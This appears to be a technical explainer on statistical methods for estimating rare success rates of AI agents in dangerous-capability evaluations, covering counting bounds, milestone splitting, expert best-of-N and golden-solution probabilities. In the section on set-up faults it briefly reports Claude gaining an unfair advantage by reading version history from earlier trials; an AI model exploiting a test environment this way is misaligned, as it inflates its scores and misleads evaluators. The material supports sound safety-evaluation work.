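# Estimating how often an AI agent completes a task when successes are rare: milestones, expert guidance and their reliability

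## Why rare successes are hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets the model act. This software, called a scaffold or harness, repeatedly prompts the model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so the agent can work through tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. Companies and outside evaluators test agents on such tasks before release, partly to find out whether an agent could do something dangerous, such as break into a network or acquire its own money and computers. An agent may fail every attempt at the hardest tasks, but the evaluator still has to judge whether it would succeed once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

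A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from its start to success, failure or the end of its budget. Runs of the same agent differ because language models normally draw their outputs at random from a probability distribution. The end-to-end success rate, written p, is the probability that one complete, unaided run finishes the task. It depends on the harness as well as the model, so the same model can have a higher p with a better harness. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

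### Direct counting

The obvious way to estimate an agent's success probability p is to run the agent N times, count the successes and divide by N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) uses this as the baseline for every other method and judges each method by its bias and variance. Bias is how far an estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it scatters when the evaluator repeats the whole measurement. If the runs are independent and the set-up stays the same, counting has no bias and a variance of p(1−p)/N.

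An unbiased estimate of a success rate can still be useless. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and an evaluator runs it 50 times. In about 95% of such experiments, the evaluator sees no successes and reports a rate of zero. In the other 5%, the evaluator sees at least one success and reports a rate of 2% or more, which is at least twenty times too high. These errors cancel on average, but no single experiment gives an estimate close to the true rate of 0.1%.

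When successes are rare, the error that matters is the error relative to the success rate p. An error of 0.01 is small when p is 0.5 but is ten times p when p is 0.001. The relative standard error over N runs is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p, which equals √((1−p)/(Np)). *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), a review for engineers who estimate the chance that a bridge or an aircraft fails, derives from this that a relative error of δ takes about 1/(pδ²) runs when p is small. At p = 0.001, a single success takes 1,000 runs on average, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000. If each run lasts an hour, that is more than eleven years of machine time. Even a relative error of 50%, which gives little more than the order of magnitude, takes about 4,000 runs.

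| End-to-end success rate | Average runs until the first success | Runs for 10% relative error | Chance that 50 runs all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 900 | 0.5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 | 61% | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 100,000 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 100 million | 99.995% | 0.1% |

Counting successes has a great strength that more efficient methods tend to give up. Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy does not depend on the shape of the set of outcomes that make up the event. The evaluator of an agent therefore does not need to know how the task can be solved, how many solutions exist or what order the steps must come in, because any run that reaches the goal counts as a success.

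### The bound from zero successes

An evaluation record with no successes gives a poor estimate of the true success rate, p, but a valid upper limit on it. The chance that N independent runs all fail is (1−p)^N. Values of p that put this chance below 5% are hard to reconcile with the record, so the evaluator sets (1−p)^N = 0.05 and solves for p. The resulting limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples the exact formula is safer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, applies the exact formula to trials without a failure and gives an upper limit on the failure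 rate of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

Fifty failed runs rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about one in seventeen. Ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failed runs, and one in a million about three million. Failed runs hardly help distinguish between rates below the limit they set. As the table shows, no successes in 50 runs is the most likely outcome whether the success rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

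A Bayesian calculation has the same problem. It starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what the evaluator believes about p before the test, and updates it on the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, the updated distribution after fifty failures has a mean of 1/52, or 1.9%, and a 95% upper limit of 5.7%. Another standard prior, proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), gives a mean of 1/102. Statisticians use both priors to represent ignorance, yet the two means differ by a factor of two. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn of this kind of conflict and recommend using real prior information. For a new agent on a new task, though, there may be little such information.

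### Why one in a thousand can matter

An agent that completes a dangerous task with probability 0.001 per run can still pose a risk, because software is easy to rerun and the agent rarely gets only one try. The chance of at least one success in n independent runs is 1 − (1−p)^n, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for chatbots, where a model may give only safe answers in a small test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A one-in-a-million event would happen about a thousand times in a billion requests.

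One success is often enough, especially when a correct result is easy to recognise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, a question about points in the plane that had stood for nearly 80 years. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The company measured how often its models solve the problem at different amounts of computation only after it had verified the proof. The proof's value didn't depend on that success rate, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the rate before the first success, when it is hardest to estimate.

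The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts may not be. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider attempts that share a hidden cause. Suppose that some unseen condition makes the task easy in one deployment out of a thousand, and that the task is impossible in all the others. Each attempt, taken alone, succeeds with probability 0.001, but a thousand attempts within one deployment are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt. An agent that learns from its failed attempts would instead raise the figure above 63%. Even a perfect measurement of p is therefore not enough to forecast the results of repeated use.

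### The DeepMind procedure

Engineers met the sample-size problem long before anyone tested AI agents. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, notes that well-designed variance reduction can, in suitable settings, make the required sample grow only with the logarithm of p. Such methods exploit knowledge of how the rare event comes about. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought knowledge of that sort to agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study whose tasks included self-proliferation, meaning that an agent sets up its own infrastructure or gathers resources. Their procedure is a series of fallbacks, and the evaluator moves down it only as far as the failures require:

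1. The evaluator runs the agent on the whole task several times. If any run succeeds, the share of successes is the estimate.
2. If none succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into milestones: checkable intermediate results that, by assumption, every run has to pass in a fixed order. The agent attempts each stage from a prepared state, as though it had already done the earlier work, which a human has in fact supplied. The product of the stage success rates estimates p.
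3. Where the agent cannot get past a milestone, the evaluator turns to expert best-of-N. Each time the agent is due to act, the model produces N candidate outputs, software ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first that seems to make progress. A formula converts the ranks of the chosen outputs into an amount of help, and the amount of help into a probability.
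4. If that fails too, the evaluator takes a golden solution, which is a complete solution written by a human, and computes the probability that the model would have produced it.

One case that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examine shows the appeal of the second step. The task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Each of two Gemini 1.0 models made ten unguided attempts at every milestone and failed all forty. With uniform priors on the stage success rates, the DeepMind researchers reported a 97.5% upper limit on p of less than one in 2,700. Forty failures on the complete task, with a uniform prior on p, would have given a limit of only about one in twelve. The milestone limit is tighter because it relies on an assumption that direct counting doesn't need, which is that a successful run must pass all four milestones in order, at the rates that hold from the prepared states.

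Højmark and colleagues conclude that milestones and expert help both reduce variance but introduce bias. Multiplying the stages' success rates leaves out solutions that skip or reorder the milestones, and the formula for expert help lowers the estimate even for steps the agent would nearly always get right.

### The probability of a golden solution

The last fallback requires no runs. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The evaluator feeds the golden solution to the model and records the probability of each token in the solution's actions, including any written reasoning, given all the text before it. Instructions and tool outputs serve only as context, so the evaluator leaves out their probabilities. Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the chance that the model would write exactly this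 solution if its tools responded the same way.

The end-to-end success rate is a sum over all the routes that lead to success:

p = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + P(route 3) + …

A golden solution supplies one term of that sum. Since no term is negative, p must be at least as large, which makes the figure a lower bound. (Strictly, this holds where the environment responds the same way every time. If a website loads on only half of all visits, the probability of the route is half of what the tokens alone suggest.)

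The bound is usually very loose. If the model gives every token in a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻²³. The same agent might still solve the task in half its runs, because it can also succeed with other variable names, a different comment or two commands in the opposite order, and the calculation ignores those solutions. The bound also shrinks as the solution gets longer, so a long, easy task can score far below a short, hard one.

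The golden-solution probability also gives only a lower bound on p, the agent's chance of success. A safety decision that relies on the agent being unlikely to succeed needs an upper bound. If fifty runs all fail and the golden solution has a probability of 10⁻²³, p could be anywhere between 10⁻²³ and about 6%.

### Faults in the set-up

Many failures are caused by flaws in the task or its grading rather than by the agent. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Its example is CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce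 exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) examined agents' logs on three benchmarks and found at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures, since an agent can hit a missing file and then fail for some other reason. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, analyzed logs from a benchmark that simulates an airline service desk and concluded that it had understated by nearly 50% how often agents could pass the same task five times in a row.

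No estimator corrects for a fault in the set-up, because all of them estimate the success rate of the set-up as it stands. If the grader rejects every correct answer, that rate is zero, and more runs will only estimate zero more precisely. Milestones are affected too if they use the same tools and the same grader. A shared fault also undermines the bound calculated from zero successes, which assumes that runs are independent. Fifty runs that all crash at the same memory limit are closer to one observation than to fifty. Faults can also inflate the success rate. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

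Telling a fault from a true inability takes some judgment. Truncated instructions and crashed tools are clearly faults, because a small repair removes them and would help on almost any task. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical point is a real limit of the agent. An agent that uses up its budget checking its work falls in between, because the obvious remedy could hurt it on other tasks. Anthropic recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs, and writing a reference solution and running it through the grader before any agent tries the task. A golden solution can serve as the reference solution, and if the grader rejects it, the absence of successes is no evidence about the agent.

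## Theory: what multiplying stage success rates gives

When the task and its grader work but the agent still never succeeds, the evaluator can divide the task into stages at milestones and measure the success rate of each stage. This replaces one very small probability, which is hard to measure, with several larger ones. Whether their product equals the end-to-end success rate p depends on the task and on where each stage attempt starts.

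### The chain rule

Suppose a task has m milestones, the last of which is the finished task. Let A₁ be the event that a run passes the first milestone, A₂ the event that it passes the first two in order, and so on up to Aₘ. No run can be in A₂ without being in A₁, so the chain rule of probability gives

P(Aₘ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁)

This is an identity and holds for any agent. The stages do not have to be independent of one another, because every factor is already conditional on the progress before it. To get the milestone estimate, the evaluator lets the agent make N attempts at each stage, counts the passes s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, and computes

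p̂ = (s₁/N) × (s₂/N) × … × (sₘ/N)

This product estimates p only under further assumptions. Every milestone must be necessary and their order must be fixed, since otherwise some successful runs lie outside Aₘ. The stage attempts must also start from states like those the agent reaches in its own runs, in the same proportions. Otherwise, sᵢ/N estimates a different conditional probability.

### Two stages at one in twenty

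If a task has two stages, each with a stage success rate of 1/20, then p is 1/400. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a (399/400)^100, or 78%, chance of seeing no success. Otherwise, the reported rate is at least 1%, four times the true rate.

With 100 attempts at each stage, about five pass at each, and 5% × 5% gives the right answer of 0.25%. The estimate is zero only when all the attempts at one stage fail, which happens about 1.2% of the time. It is still rough, because three passes at each stage would give 0.09% and eight at each would give 0.64%.

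The exact variance takes a few lines. If the stage fractions are independent, the mean of the squared product is the product of the mean squares. For one stage the mean square is pᵢ² + pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/N, which equals pᵢ²(1 + aᵢ/N) with aᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1. Subtracting p² and dividing by p² gives the relative variance:

(1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N)…(1 + aₘ/N) − 1

Here both aᵢ are 19, so the relative variance is 1.19² − 1 = 0.416. Direct counting has a relative variance of (1/p − 1)/N = 3.99, about 9.6 times as much. Milestones therefore reduce the relative standard error from 200% to 65%.

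In their appendix, Højmark and colleagues use a first-order approximation that keeps only the sum of the aᵢ/N. This gives 0.38 instead of 0.416, and a ratio of 10.5. The gap is small here but widens when the stages are hard and there are few attempts.

Their conclusion, that milestones never increase the variance, also holds for the exact formula. Write x for 1/N and consider

f(x) = (1 + a₁x)(1 + a₂x)…(1 + aₘx) − 1

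Expanding f gives a polynomial with no negative coefficients, so f is convex for x ≥ 0. At x = 0, f is 0, and at x = 1 each factor is 1/pᵢ, so f(1) = 1/p − 1. A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between two of its points, so f(x) ≤ x·f(1) for every x between 0 and 1. The left side is the relative variance of the milestone estimate, and the right side is that of direct counting. They are equal only if N is 1 or at most one stage is uncertain. The proof requires independent stage fractions, which an evaluator does not always have.

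### Cost and the number of milestones

The comparison of 100 complete runs with 200 stage attempts is fair if each stage takes half a run and failed runs continue to the end of their budget. If the evaluator can instead see immediately that a run has missed the first milestone, and stops it, 95% of runs end after one stage. The average run then takes 1.05 stages, so the same total budget covers about 190 runs, and the advantage of milestones drops from 9.6 to about 5.

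*Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*, by Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde, defines efficiency as one divided by the product of cost and variance. This measure is sensible for agent evaluations too. The cost should also include the human work of building prepared states, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave out of their count of the evidence an audit needs.

Adding more milestones helps less and less. The table keeps p at 1/400 and divides the task into equally hard stages.

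| Milestones | Stage success rate | Relative standard error, 100 attempts at every stage | Relative standard error, 400 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct counting) | 0.25% | 200% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% | 45% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% | 44% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% | 58% |

The third column applies if halving a stage also halves the resources needed to run it. As the number of stages grows, the relative variance then falls towards a limit of roughly ln(1/p)/N, which *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) also states. For p = 1/400 this limit corresponds to a standard error of about 25%, so eight milestones already give most of the benefit.

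The last column applies if every attempt uses the same resources however short the stage is, for instance because setting up the environment uses most of them. Too many milestones then make the estimate worse. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, found that the best stage success rate for a fixed total number of samples is about 0.2, and that anything from 0.1 to 0.3 does nearly as well.

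Where the milestones fall matters as much as how many there are. For a given number of stages, the variance is smallest when all are equally hard. If the two stages had success rates of 1/2 and 1/200 instead of 1/20 each, the milestone estimate would still have half the variance of direct counting, because success at the harder stage would be nearly as rare as success at the whole task.

### The Bayesian interval

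To calculate an upper limit on p, the DeepMind researchers start with the uniform priors on the stage success rates. After s passes in N attempts at a stage, that stage's prior becomes a beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1, with parameters s + 1 and N − s + 1. Multiplying independent draws from the stages' distributions gives a distribution for p. The researchers use its 97.5th percentile as the upper limit.

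With five passes in 100 attempts at each of the two stages, each beta distribution has a mean of 6/102, and the product has a mean of 0.35%. The simple estimate is 0.25%, so the priors raise it by more than a third. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.09% to about 0.85%. The priors matter more with ten attempts per stage than with a hundred. They matter most when no attempt passes at any stage, because the upper limit then depends only on the priors and the number of attempts.

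The interval covers only the sampling error from a finite number of independent attempts. It does not cover errors from successes by other routes or from unrepresentative starting states. More attempts narrow the interval around the value the product converges to, even if that value is wrong.

The product of beta distributions can understate even the sampling error. Zuev and colleagues built the same product for subset simulation, an engineering method that also multiplies stage rates. They tested it on a problem with a known failure probability of 0.001, using three stages of 1,000 samples. The distribution from a single experiment had a relative spread of 16%, but the estimates from 50 repetitions had a spread of 28%. For a simulated six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, the corresponding figures were 13% and 20%. Subset simulation draws correlated samples, but the beta distributions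 treat them as independent. Agent evaluations can have a similar problem, explained in the discussion of resampling below.

### Successes that the product misses

The end-to-end success rate is P(Aₘ) plus the probability of succeeding in some other way. With suitable starting states and an accurate grader, the milestone estimate converges to P(Aₘ) alone, so it is too low. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with measured end-to-end rates on ten tasks, counting a run as a success whenever its final answer was right, and the estimates fell below the measured rates. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

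One cause is that the agent may take the steps in a different order. In "Build product", one of the DeepMind tasks, the second milestone is signing up for a recipe-data service and the third is installing the web framework Flask, but either can come first. A tolerant grader will still pass an agent that installs Flask first, as long as it signs up within the same stage attempt. The agent fails the stage if the grader is strict or the budget runs out before it signs up.

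An agent may also be able to skip a stage. Suppose the first stage produces an answer with twelve possible values. The agent works it out 5% of the time, and with the right value it finishes the task half the time, so the milestone estimate is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. But an agent that fails the first stage can guess the value, and it guesses correctly one time in twelve. That adds 0.95 × 1/12 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points, for a true rate of about 6.5%.

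The estimate can also miss routes that the evaluator did not foresee. A grader that checks for an intermediate speed in kilometres per hour will fail an agent that calculates in marathons per hour, even if its final answer is right. Unforeseen routes matter more as the estimate gets smaller, so the method is most prone to this error when successes are too rare to count directly. A shortcut that works once in a thousand runs adds little to a planned route that works 10% of the time. If the stage rates for the planned route multiply to one in 100,000, the same shortcut makes the true rate about a hundred times the estimate.

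Finally, the grader can miss real progress. Højmark and colleagues asked the agent to submit intermediate answers at set points, so an agent that did the work but forgot to submit it would fail the milestone. If the grader misses 10% of genuine passes at each of five stages, the estimate falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what it should be. Asking for these submissions also shows the agent how to divide up the task, which may change its success rate. Højmark and colleagues therefore used the same prompt for their complete runs.

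A grader that is too generous causes the opposite error, an overestimate, but only with prepared states. If the true stage success rate is 1% and the check wrongly accepts 5% of failures, the measured rate is about 6%. The next stage then starts from a prepared state where the work really is complete, so nothing corrects the error. If the next stage starts instead from the states the agent reached itself and that passed the check, the bad ones will mostly fail there, and the product will be right on average. With these self-reached states, it is safer to make a doubtful check lenient than strict.

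### Prepared and self-reached states

A prepared state includes the running programs, the conversation so far and the remaining budget, as well as the files on disk. Højmark and colleagues restarted the agent from its own earlier transcripts. Each run was limited to 30 messages, so they saved the number left along with the text. An agent that starts stage three from a prepared state with a full budget has an advantage it would not have had in a complete run.

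A stage success rate is an average over starting states. Suppose that 20% of the agent's runs that pass the first milestone end in a tidy state, from which the agent passes the second milestone 21% of the time. The other 80% leave a mess, such as undocumented files or a wrong note in the conversation, and from there the agent passes 1% of the time. The stage success rate is then 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%, as in the earlier example. An evaluator who prepares one tidy state from a golden solution will measure 21% and overestimate p by a factor of about four.

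Multiplying stage success rates can also give an estimate that is too low. An agent may do worse from a correct state prepared by a human than from one it reached itself, because the human's working style may be unfamiliar to the model or the human may leave out notes that the agent would have written for itself.

Prepared states also break any link between the stages. The hidden shared cause that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe is an extreme case. Suppose it is present with probability r and alone decides every attempt. Two milestones measured separately then each have a success rate of r, and the product is r², but in a single run the agent passes both with probability r. With r = 1/20, the milestone estimate is 1/400 and the true success rate is 1/20. Something similar could happen if the agent settles early on a correct reading of the task, since that reading helps at every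 later step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the claim that rates from prepared states limit the rates in real use, and they note that the audit does not test it.

### Resampling the agent's own states

Højmark and colleagues avoided most of these problems by drawing each starting state at random from the agent's earlier successes. The agent made 100 attempts at the first milestone. For each of 100 attempts at the second, they randomly picked a transcript that had passed the first and had the agent continue from there. They repeated this for every later stage.

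Specialists in rare-event simulation call this procedure fixed-effort splitting. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes it as keeping the number of copies constant by resampling from the survivors at each level. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) uses a version of it to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. He saves a checkpoint whenever a simulated network reaches the next level of trouble, draws from the checkpoints with replacement, and continues each copy with fresh randomness.

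If the milestones are necessary, this estimate is unbiased, and the proof for two stages is short. Suppose s of the N first-stage attempts pass, and let r(state) be the chance of passing the second milestone from a given state. A second-stage attempt starts from a random member of the pool, so the expected second fraction is the sum of r over the pool divided by s. Multiplying by the first fraction, s/N, cancels the s:

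(s/N) × (sum of r over the pool)/s = (sum of r over the pool)/N

Each first-stage attempt therefore contributes r(state)/N if it passes and nothing if it fails. The average of the total over all possible first-stage results, including the zeros when no attempt passes, is the probability of passing both milestones. The same argument extends to longer tasks, one stage at a time. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove a more general result in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, for a version that chooses its levels as it runs. Their result holds for any measure of progress and any number of copies, provided that the current state contains everything that affects the future.

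Subset simulation, which Højmark and colleagues describe as closely related to the method, fills each stage differently. It sets each threshold so that a chosen share of the samples passes, often a tenth, then makes small random changes to the passing samples and keeps the changed versions that still pass. This suits an earthquake model with a thousand numerical inputs better than an agent's transcript. It also makes the stage estimates correlated, which leaves a small bias of order 1/N. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes this bias as negligible compared with the scatter.

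The evaluator has to fix the number of attempts at each stage beforehand. If they instead repeat a stage until the agent passes once and report one divided by the number of attempts, a true rate of 5% gives an estimate of 15.8% on average. Two such stages multiply to about 2.5%, ten times the true value of 0.25%. López does end stages based on their results, to save computation, but he limits the resulting bias by requiring a large number of passes.

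### Small pools and narrow intervals

The estimate is unbiased, but a small pool of passing states makes it vary more than the earlier formula suggests. In the example with good and poor states, 100 first-stage attempts leave about five states to start the second stage from. The probability that all five are poor is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If they are, making 10,000 second-stage attempts instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of the 1% success rate from poor states.

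The relative standard error in this case is 96%, compared with 65% when all states are equally good. Using 100 complete runs instead would give 4.3 times the variance, down from 9.6 times when all states are equally good. Even with unlimited second-stage attempts, the error would be 84%. An interval built from multiplied beta distributions doesn't account for this extra variance, because it uses only the numbers of passes and attempts at each stage.

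Allen and colleagues call the variation between starting points the landscape variance, and note that only sampling more starting points can reduce it. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019) explains that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution only when all the attempts begin from the same state. It recommends sampling the early milestones thoroughly, because the starting points for every later stage derive from them.

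With more than two stages, the errors can accumulate. If good states at the first milestone tend to lead to good states at the second, a lucky first pool raises all the later stage estimates. The number of distinct ancestors also shrinks, which Allen and colleagues compare to genetic drift. They warn that when the pools are small, the paths that reach the end may all descend from a few starting points. Their variance formulas, which leave out correlations between stages, matched simulations of a simple two-dimensional system very well but could be wrong by a factor of about ten for a genetic switch and for a polymer passing through a pore. An agent that carries its whole conversation from stage to stage seems closer to the latter two systems.

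An evaluator can check for the problem by making the same number of attempts from each saved state and comparing the number of passes. In the example, with 20 attempts per state, the number of passes per state would have a variance of 0.95 if every state had a 5% success rate, but the mixture of good and poor states gives about 3.4. A more direct check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from the beginning, with a new pool each time, and use the scatter between repetitions as the error. This takes more runs, but the standard error then includes the dependence between stages.

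Better milestones can also reduce the variance of the estimate. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) separates out the part of the variance that arises when states at the same level have different chances of reaching the next. That part disappears if all states at a level have the same chance. For an agent, "the server answers a test request" may be a better milestone than "the configuration file exists", since a file can exist and be useless.

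Saving states that the agent reached itself is practical, at least inside a sandbox. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical software. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone check, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace and the agent's context, and later attempts continue from there. The system is meant to find a complete solution, and the agent receives guidance on each subtask, so the pass rates would not estimate the success rate of an unaided run. Copying states is harder outside a sandbox, because nobody can restore a website to its state before the agent registered an account, and several copies of the agent cannot all spend the same money.

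### Tasks that suit the method

Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, another of the DeepMind tasks, fits the assumptions about as well as a realistic task can. The agent downloads the software, uses it to create a wallet, and generates an address from the wallet, so each step depends on the one before. But a capable agent could skip the download and write a short script that generates a key and derives an address. If the evaluator would accept that address, downloading the software is not a strictly necessary milestone. The milestone "the agent holds a private key" would be necessary on either route.

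A fixed sequence of milestones is a bad fit for fixing several bugs in a program, because the bugs can be fixed in any order. Suppose a program has five bugs and an agent fixes all of them in 12% of its runs, with each of the 120 possible orders equally likely. If the milestones are "bug A fixed", then "bug B fixed" and so on, and the grader only counts them in that order, the milestone estimate converges to 12%/120, or 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues use debugging a large codebase as their example of a task where any fixed sequence is artificial.

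Some tasks of this kind can use milestones based on counts. "At least one bug fixed", "at least two fixed" and so on are necessary milestones in a fixed order, whichever bugs the agent starts with. But an agent will probably fix the easy bugs first, so when it has fixed three of five, the two hardest will probably remain. A prepared state with three bugs fixed at random would leave easier work, making the estimated success rate for the next stage too high. Count-based milestones therefore need starting states that the agent reached itself, and enough of them to represent the different combinations of remaining bugs.

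## Theory: turning expert help into a probability

The DeepMind procedure falls back on expert best-of-N when a task does not fit a fixed list of milestones, such as fixing bugs in any order, or when the agent never gets past one of the milestones. An agent that needs little help from the expert is presumably close to succeeding alone, and the method tries to estimate its probability of doing so from how much help it needs.

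### From ranks to bits

Each time the agent is due to act, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model produces N outputs for the same prompt, and software drops the duplicates.
2. The software ranks the remaining outputs by joint probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to their tokens.
3. The expert reads down the list and takes the first output that seems to make progress. The agent carries it out.
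4. If that output has rank i, the expert's help counts as log2(i(i+1)) bits.

When the agent reaches the goal, the evaluator adds up these expert bits. A total of b bits gives an estimated success rate of 2^−b, which equals the product of the factors 1/(i(i+1)) for every step.

| Rank of the chosen output | Expert bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1/20 |
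| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

If the expert takes ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step run, the total is 8.2 bits and the estimate is 1/288.

The formula comes from information theory. An efficient code uses −log2(π) bits to name an item that has probability π, so the number of bits depends on how probable each rank is beforehand. The DeepMind researchers chose the prior 1/(i(i+1)), which equals 1/i − 1/(i+1). When the terms are added, all but the first and last parts cancel, so the first N terms sum to 1 − 1/(N+1) and the whole series sums to 1. The prior falls with rank, so a less likely choice takes more bits. Højmark and colleagues explain that it also spreads the probability more evenly than an alternative such as 1/2^i, which would assign 16 bits to rank 16.

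This prior is the same for every model, task and step. The model's own probabilities only set the order of the list. A top-ranked output therefore takes one bit whether the model would write it 99% of the time or once in ten thousand attempts.

The bits add up quickly over a long task. If the expert takes the top output at each of twenty steps, the estimate is already about one in a million. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), Google's technical report on a family of open models, lists the expert bits that three models needed to solve ten self-proliferation challenges. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046, Gemma 2 27B needed 12,462 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed 13,026. Even the lowest total averages about 1,100 bits per challenge, which would convert to a success rate of about 10⁻³³³, though the report doesn't make this conversion. The bits look reasonable as a way to compare models on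 the same tasks, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, which needed the fewest, also passed the most milestones (25 of 45), and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which needed the most, passed the fewest (16 of 45).

### Importance weights

Højmark and colleagues compare expert best-of-N with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The evaluator samples from an altered distribution q, in which the event is common, and multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the alteration:

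E_p[X] = Σ p(x) X(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × X(x) = E_q[wX], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here x is a complete run, p(x) is its probability when the agent acts alone, and q(x) is its probability when the expert chooses. X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its average under p is the end-to-end success rate. The identity holds only if q(x) is above zero for every successful run the agent could produce alone. If the expert always rejects a route that works, the estimate leaves that route out, as a milestone estimate does. The environment's response probabilities are the same under p and q, so they cancel in the weight, which is then a product of one factor for each choice.

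Suppose that a share s of the model's outputs make progress at some step, and that the expert goes through them in random order and accepts the first that does. Each output that makes progress is then 1/s times as likely as in an unaided run, so its weight is s. The weight is 0.02 if 2% of outputs make progress and 0.99 if 99% do. The factor 1/(i(i+1)), by contrast, can't exceed 1/2, however easy the step.

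The correct weight also cannot be below 1/N, where N is the number of outputs sampled at each step. The expert can choose an output only if it appears among those samples, and an output with probability π appears with probability 1 − (1−π)^N, which is at most Nπ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which studies systems that draw several outputs and keep the best, uses the same expression to bound how far the selection can move a model from its original behaviour. Højmark and colleagues drew 16 outputs per step, so their correct weights cannot be below 1/16. The rank-based factor is already below that limit at rank 4.

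This limit gives a lower bound on the agent's unaided end-to-end success rate. If guided runs succeed with probability g and take at most k steps, that rate is at least g/N^k. The bound is loose, but it holds however the expert chooses.

The error in the rank-based factor depends on how hard the step is. The table assumes 16 independent outputs in random order, and a list with no acceptable output counts as zero. An accurate method would give an average equal to the share in the left column.

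| Share of outputs that make progress | Average factor from expert best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 0.93% |

The factor is nearly right for hard steps. When s is small, the first acceptable output has a probability close to s of falling at any given rank. The prior sums to nearly one, so the average factor is about s. Most of the error comes from the easy steps, and a long task may have dozens of them. An agent that passes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes 35% of its runs, but the average estimate would be 0.05%.

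Sorting the outputs can also make the estimate too high. Suppose that 5% of the model's outputs are one short command, that only this command works, and that all the other outputs are longer and individually less probable. The command appears among 16 samples 56% of the time and ranks first whenever it appears, so the average factor is 28% rather than 5%. Joint probability generally favours short outputs, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below one. A correct but long script can therefore end up far down the list.

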